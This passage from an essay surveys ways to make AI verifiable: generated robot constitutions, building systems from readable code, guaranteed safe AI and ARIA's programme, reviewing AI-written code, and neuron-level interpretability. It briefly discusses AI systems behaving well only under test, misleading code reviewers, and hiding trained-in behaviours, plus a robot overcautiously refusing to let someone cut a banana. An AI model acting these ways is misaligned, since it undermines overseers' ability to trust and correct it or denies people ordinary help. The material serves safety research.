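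| Constitution | Normal test | Reversed test | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Nine rules by Anthropic | 86.4% | 69.8% | 78.1% |
| 32 generated rules | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

Sermanet and colleagues report that the best generated constitution outperformed the hand-written ones. It did on average, but most of its lead came from the reversed test. In the normal test, it was only 1.3 points ahead of Anthropic's nine rules, and the 32 generated rules did worse than no constitution. The comparison with no constitution is also uneven, because without one the model had to judge whether an instruction was undesirable, a vaguer question than whether it broke a rule.

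Automatic amendment did not always help either. Five rounds of amendment raised the average for the 32 generated rules from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the average for Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. The effect of a constitution also depends on the model. On questions based on hospital injury reports, Asimov's laws raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 90.6% to 92.0% and lowered Gemini's from 89.7% to 87.6%.

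These constitutions are much weaker than a barrier function or a shield, because a learned model has to interpret them and no separate software enforces its interpretation. In a live demonstration, a model refused to let somebody cut a banana because it classed the banana as fragile. Most of the evidence comes from questions about scenes, so it does not show how often a robot would act safely. Sermanet and colleagues warn that their constitutions are for research, not for uses that need safety guarantees.

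They also say people should review a constitution carefully before using it. The highest-scoring one has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, and few reviewers could check it for conflicts. Another generated constitution, with 32 rules and about 12,500 characters, averaged 82.3% and would be far easier to review.

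## Proposals to build general AI from readable parts

A safety filter works even if nobody understands the robot's controller, because engineers can state in advance what the robot must not do. Such limits are much harder to state for general AI, meaning a system that could do most of the intellectual work people do, because nobody can list every harm it might cause while running a company or designing a drug. Some researchers therefore want to build the whole system, or at least everything needed to check it, from parts that people can read.

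In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) start their case from the limits of testing. They point out that users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. A more capable system might also recognise a test and behave well only while it lasted. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. With a better theory of structures, engineers later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

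### Search and design

Alex Flint's *Search versus design* (2020) explains why it is hard to understand learned systems as well as engineers understand a bridge. In search, which includes training a neural network, engineers choose a measure of success and a computer tries many candidates, keeping whatever scores best. In design, people build a thing piece by piece and keep rearranging it into parts that each have a simple and accurate description, which Flint calls a helpful story. For instance, a programmer can store a row in a database and get it back without knowing where on the disk it is.

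Suppose someone needs a program to sort whole numbers, and a single mistake would kill people. A trained network may sort every test list correctly, but that doesn't guarantee it will correctly sort longer lists or larger numbers than those tested. A designed program might take the numbers one at a time and insert each into its place among those already sorted. Each insertion keeps the sorted numbers in order, which proves that the method works for a list of any length, as no number of tests could.

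Flint calls a product comprehensible if it consists of comprehensible parts joined by a limited amount of extra work. A car meets this definition, but a tree does not, even though biologists have studied trees for centuries.

Flint considers explanations added after training a poor substitute for readable parts. In one method, researchers trained medical networks so that a simple decision tree would give nearly the same answers. The tree agreed with the network in about 85% to 90% of test cases, but it could not explain the network's answers in the rest, where a doctor might most want an explanation.

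Search has the important advantage that computers can do it automatically, and it improves as computing power grows. In 2020 nobody knew how to automate design, and Flint called for research on the problem.

### Constructability

In 2024, Épiphanie Gédéon and Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, of the French safety organisation CeSIA, proposed a way to build general AI from readable parts, which they call constructability. Developers would start with an ordinary program and have language models improve it, instead of training one large network. A model would propose a change that adds an ability or corrects a mistake. Other models, automatic tests, simulations and people would check the change before it became part of the program. Reviewers could remove dangerous skills before release, and the system would not go on learning afterwards. Early versions would still contain small neural networks for narrow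 tasks.

Their best precedent is the chess program Stockfish, which used no deep learning before 2020. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2,748 to 3,528, while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. Under the usual rating formula, a 780-point gap means the newer version should take about 99% of the points in a match against the older one. So people can greatly improve a program without making it much longer, at least in a game with fixed rules.

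They offer only a rough estimate of how much code general ability would take. A person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts. At ten lines of code per concept, that is 100 million lines, about as many as they estimate for macOS.

They also built a prototype that recognises one class of flowers, mostly daisies, in photographs. They used the language model Claude to help draw up a graph of how visual features combine, in which petals and a central disk make a flower head. Another program cut each photograph into segments. They trained one small network to recognise petals, another to recognise disks, and a third to combine them. The third network identified flower heads with 85% accuracy.

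The full system was right 76% of the time on a set in which half of the pictures showed the flower, so guessing would score 50%. A small network trained in the usual way scored 92%, so the readable design made three times as many mistakes. The researchers had wanted language models to sort the image segments, but did it by hand because the models were too unreliable. The graph also kept growing as Claude added details from more images.

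Gédéon and Segerie describe three goals that constructability might reach, depending on how well it works. The ratings are their own.

| Goal | Feasibility | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Many narrow systems that work together, such as a home robot with separate programs for washing dishes and walking the dog | Very feasible | Very safe, but unstable in the very long run |
| A language model writes a more capable successor in plain code | Feasible | Unsafe, but might lead to a stable outcome |
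| People and models gradually take a large network apart and rewrite it as code | Very hard | Fairly safe |

Gédéon and Segerie call their reasoning speculative and are less confident in their argument for the method's safety than in the one for its feasibility. The method needs a very capable AI to do the programming, and developers can currently make one only by deep learning. Developers would have to keep that AI confined and inspect everything it wrote, and laboratories would have to agree not to release such models directly. Gédéon and Segerie think this agreement would be very unstable. They also assume, as a working hypothesis, that the AI doing the programming is not deeply deceptive.

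### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues don't require the AI itself to be readable. In their scheme, guaranteed safe AI, it can be an opaque network as long as three other components establish that its behaviour is acceptable:

- The world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- The safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces a proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it fails to.

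Proponents expect these components to be easier to understand than the AI. The rules of chess, for example, are much simpler than a program that plays chess well.

One proposed use is screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can obtain the sequence of a dangerous pathogen. The table uses invented errors to show where experts could go wrong.

| Component | Content in DNA screening | Possible expert error |
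|---|---|---|
| World model | How a molecule's structure relates to disease | Biologists leave out a way for two harmless sequences to combine into a dangerous one |
| Safety specification | Reject any sequence whose risk of harmful use exceeds a limit | Officials set the limit too high, or count harm to people but not to crops |
| Verifier | Proof that the system rejects every such sequence | A programming mistake makes the checker accept an invalid proof |

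The verifier is the least worrying of the three. A proof checker can be as short as a few hundred lines, so experts can examine it thoroughly and then trust its result, even when an untrusted AI found the proof. An error in the world model or the specification is more serious because the proof remains valid even though its conclusion is false, as happened with the robot on the wet floor.

Dalrymple and colleagues want the guarantee to reflect uncertainty about the world model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system with a proof covering n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least

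(1 − ε)ⁿ

The guaranteed chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely is only 37% if ε is 1 in 1,000, but 99% if ε is 1 in 100,000. However, people have to estimate ε, and experts who have overlooked a danger will probably set it too low.

Specifications are hard to write because nobody has a precise definition of harm that covers every situation, so engineers use substitutes that are easier to measure. A home robot that followed a rule never to press hard on a person, for example, might be unable to lift someone who had fallen. A substitute that works in ordinary situations can also fail once a powerful system optimises against it. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications from 0 to 7 by how much safety they would provide. Rules in ordinary language that an opaque AI interprets, like the robot constitutions that Google DeepMind tested, are at level 2.

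The world model must also cover people, whom nobody can predict accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. A wider range leaves fewer useful actions that meet this requirement. If the range includes a pedestrian stepping off the pavement at any moment, a car could hardly drive down a busy street.

Critics may object that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on assumptions about the world, and a written model at least lets outsiders see and challenge them. This is a good argument for auditability, but visible assumptions can still be false and go uncorrected. The published kidney equation kept its race multiplier for years after outsiders could see it.

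### What ARIA kept and what it dropped

Dalrymple tried to put these ideas into practice as director of Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The original 2024 plan was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees in areas such as energy grids. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies the AI's actions.

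ARIA has since abandoned much of that plan. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, it stopped selecting a team to develop specialised AI for the scheme. Dalrymple explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving so fast that they would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million to mathematical tools.

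ARIA later cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems. *Safeguarded AI* explains that progress had disproved the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers little protection from a model that people can use without it. Projects already under way continued, including one that interviewed more than 80 people in the pharmaceutical industry and built mathematical models of its supply chains.

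In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, the new director, Nora Ammann, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now builds open-source tools that AI agents can use to write software and prove things about it, beginning with cybersecurity. This work has a good precedent in an earlier American programme, where seL4, a small operating system core with a mathematical proof of correctness, withstood sustained attacks by professional testers, including on a crewed helicopter.

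This goal is much narrower than a guarantee for general AI but more realistic, because engineers can state exactly what a firewall should let through, while nobody can state exactly what makes advice good. Even so, Ammann expects that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to check.

### Readable lines in an unreadable program

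Constructability depends more heavily on human readers, because they have to understand the whole program. XCON's maintainers could read every rule but still struggled to predict what a change would affect. The number of possible interactions between parts grows much faster than the program. Ten million concepts can form about 50 trillion pairs, and some faults involve three or more parts.

Flint recognises this problem. Programmers who keep adding code without reorganising it produce code that nobody can follow, and those who divide a program into parts too early base the parts on a wrong idea of the problem. A readable program therefore needs constant reorganisation, which Flint considers the most mysterious step to automate.

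A reader can also be wrong about one of the parts, even when every line is readable. While writing a small tool for Google's cloud service, Flint received the error code 403, which by convention means that access is forbidden. Flint spent some time changing how the tool logged in, but the service was returning the code because the project did not exist yet.

An AI that writes code might even deliberately mislead the people who read that code. Human programmers have competed in the Underhanded C Contest to write code that looks innocent but does something harmful. Strict coding rules can make this harder. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, requires nearly every loop to have a limit on repetitions that software can verify. Such rules prevent some kinds of fault, but a program can follow them and still not do what its users want.

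Another objection is that people have many skills they cannot write down. Nobody has hand-written a program that recognises everyday objects as well as a trained network does. Gédéon and Segerie reply that people are slow programmers and that AI may succeed where they failed. They cite Eureka, in which a language model wrote better scoring rules for training robots than experts did. But those rules only define success. The robot still has to learn the movement, and that skill ends up in a network. The daisy prototype is more direct evidence, and its written structure lowered accuracy by 16 points.

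Language models have become much better programmers since 2024. Ammann cites a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line scientific toolkit without help, work that would take a person an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. This progress removes one obstacle to constructability, but it gives the reviewers far more code to read.

### When people stop reading the code

The best evidence on review comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study of an ordinary software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer announced that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The study covers 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to a program) by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

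The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90% of the changes, and the total number of changes was 3.1 times what it had been in early 2025. The number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automatic AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

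These percentages understate the shift, because the total was growing too. The table converts them into numbers of changes, starting from 100.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed the change and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more changes than before, so they had not stopped working. But the number of changes that nobody reviewed rose ninefold. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61.

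He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. These measures are weak, as the researchers acknowledge. They miss security incidents, code that is becoming harder to maintain, and defects that nobody has noticed, which would include a hidden dangerous behaviour.

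This was one company with an unlimited budget for AI tools, trying to ship software quickly. A laboratory building general AI could require that a person understand every change before it goes in. At ten lines a minute, one person would need about 83 working years to read 100 million lines once, so a few hundred reviewers could finish in months. Keeping up with revisions would be harder, and a competitor that skipped the reading would move faster.

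AI reviewers can help people check AI-written code, but they may miss the same faults as the AI that wrote it. Where it applies, formal proof reduces the work of reviewing more reliably. A checker can confirm that a program meets its specification for every possible input, so people only have to read the specification. A firewall's specification might be a few pages long, but nobody knows how to write one for a general assistant.

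### Reading a learned network afterwards

If people could read a trained network, there would be less reason to accept the drawbacks of building a system from readable parts. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a network's units, called neurons, and the connections between them produce its behaviour. For years most researchers in the field thought that studying single neurons was unpromising, because many seemed to respond to unrelated things. One neuron in the image network InceptionV1, for example, responded to both cats and cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons to give each concept its own uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts.

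In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread this evidence. Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape common to both. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of the original InceptionV1. After making ordinary improvements to the architecture, while keeping the same size and training data, Cammarata found 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. Cammarata also claims that about 90% of neurons in language models have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately.

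The essay offers its argument as a working hypothesis, and some experts are not persuaded. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, quotes two. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models.

Cammarata's colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others (2026) found in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that only a few neurons matter at a time. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the active parts of one language model and switched off the rest, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) then tested 23 open models with the same limit on error. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number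 of them. Between the smallest and largest Gemma 3 models, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose about twentyfold. An auditor of a larger model would therefore have much more to read.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap, two researchers at Anthropic, studied what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They switched neurons off or moved their outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and its output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

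One of their examples shows why a neuron's description needs checking. A neuron in Llama 3.1 8B makes the word "John" more likely, whether the name refers to the password-cracking program John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel, but an automatic description of when the neuron activates does not mention John. P-NET's pathway names could mislead in a similar way. With a plain program, by contrast, reviewers read the same text that runs, although its comments can still be wrong.

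Neither Cammarata nor Shone and Dunlap measured whether a person who had read the neurons could predict what a model would do in a new situation, or catch a harmful plan in time. A network can be hard to understand as a whole even if each neuron is clear, just as a program can be even if each line is clear. Rare exceptions may matter too. If 5,000 neurons helped produce one word and 1% of them were ambiguous, the word would still have 50 ambiguous contributions. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the original aims of interpretability research included anticipating problems before they appear in use, which is a much stricter test than describing neurons on familiar text.

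A companion study by the same Anthropic researchers, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, does test some safety uses. Neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in models through further training. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that an auditor would find every such behaviour or know when none was left.

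Anthropic's main interpretability team has meanwhile moved away from trying to understand networks completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that models do not put into words and tracing the causes of incidents. One reason is that newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so people can learn less from reading their output.

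Researchers could compare the two approaches by hiding the same harmful behaviour in a plain-code system and in a trained network, then giving auditors equal time to find it. The result would mean little unless the two systems had similar abilities, but so far the plain-code approach has produced a daisy detector that performed worse than a small network.
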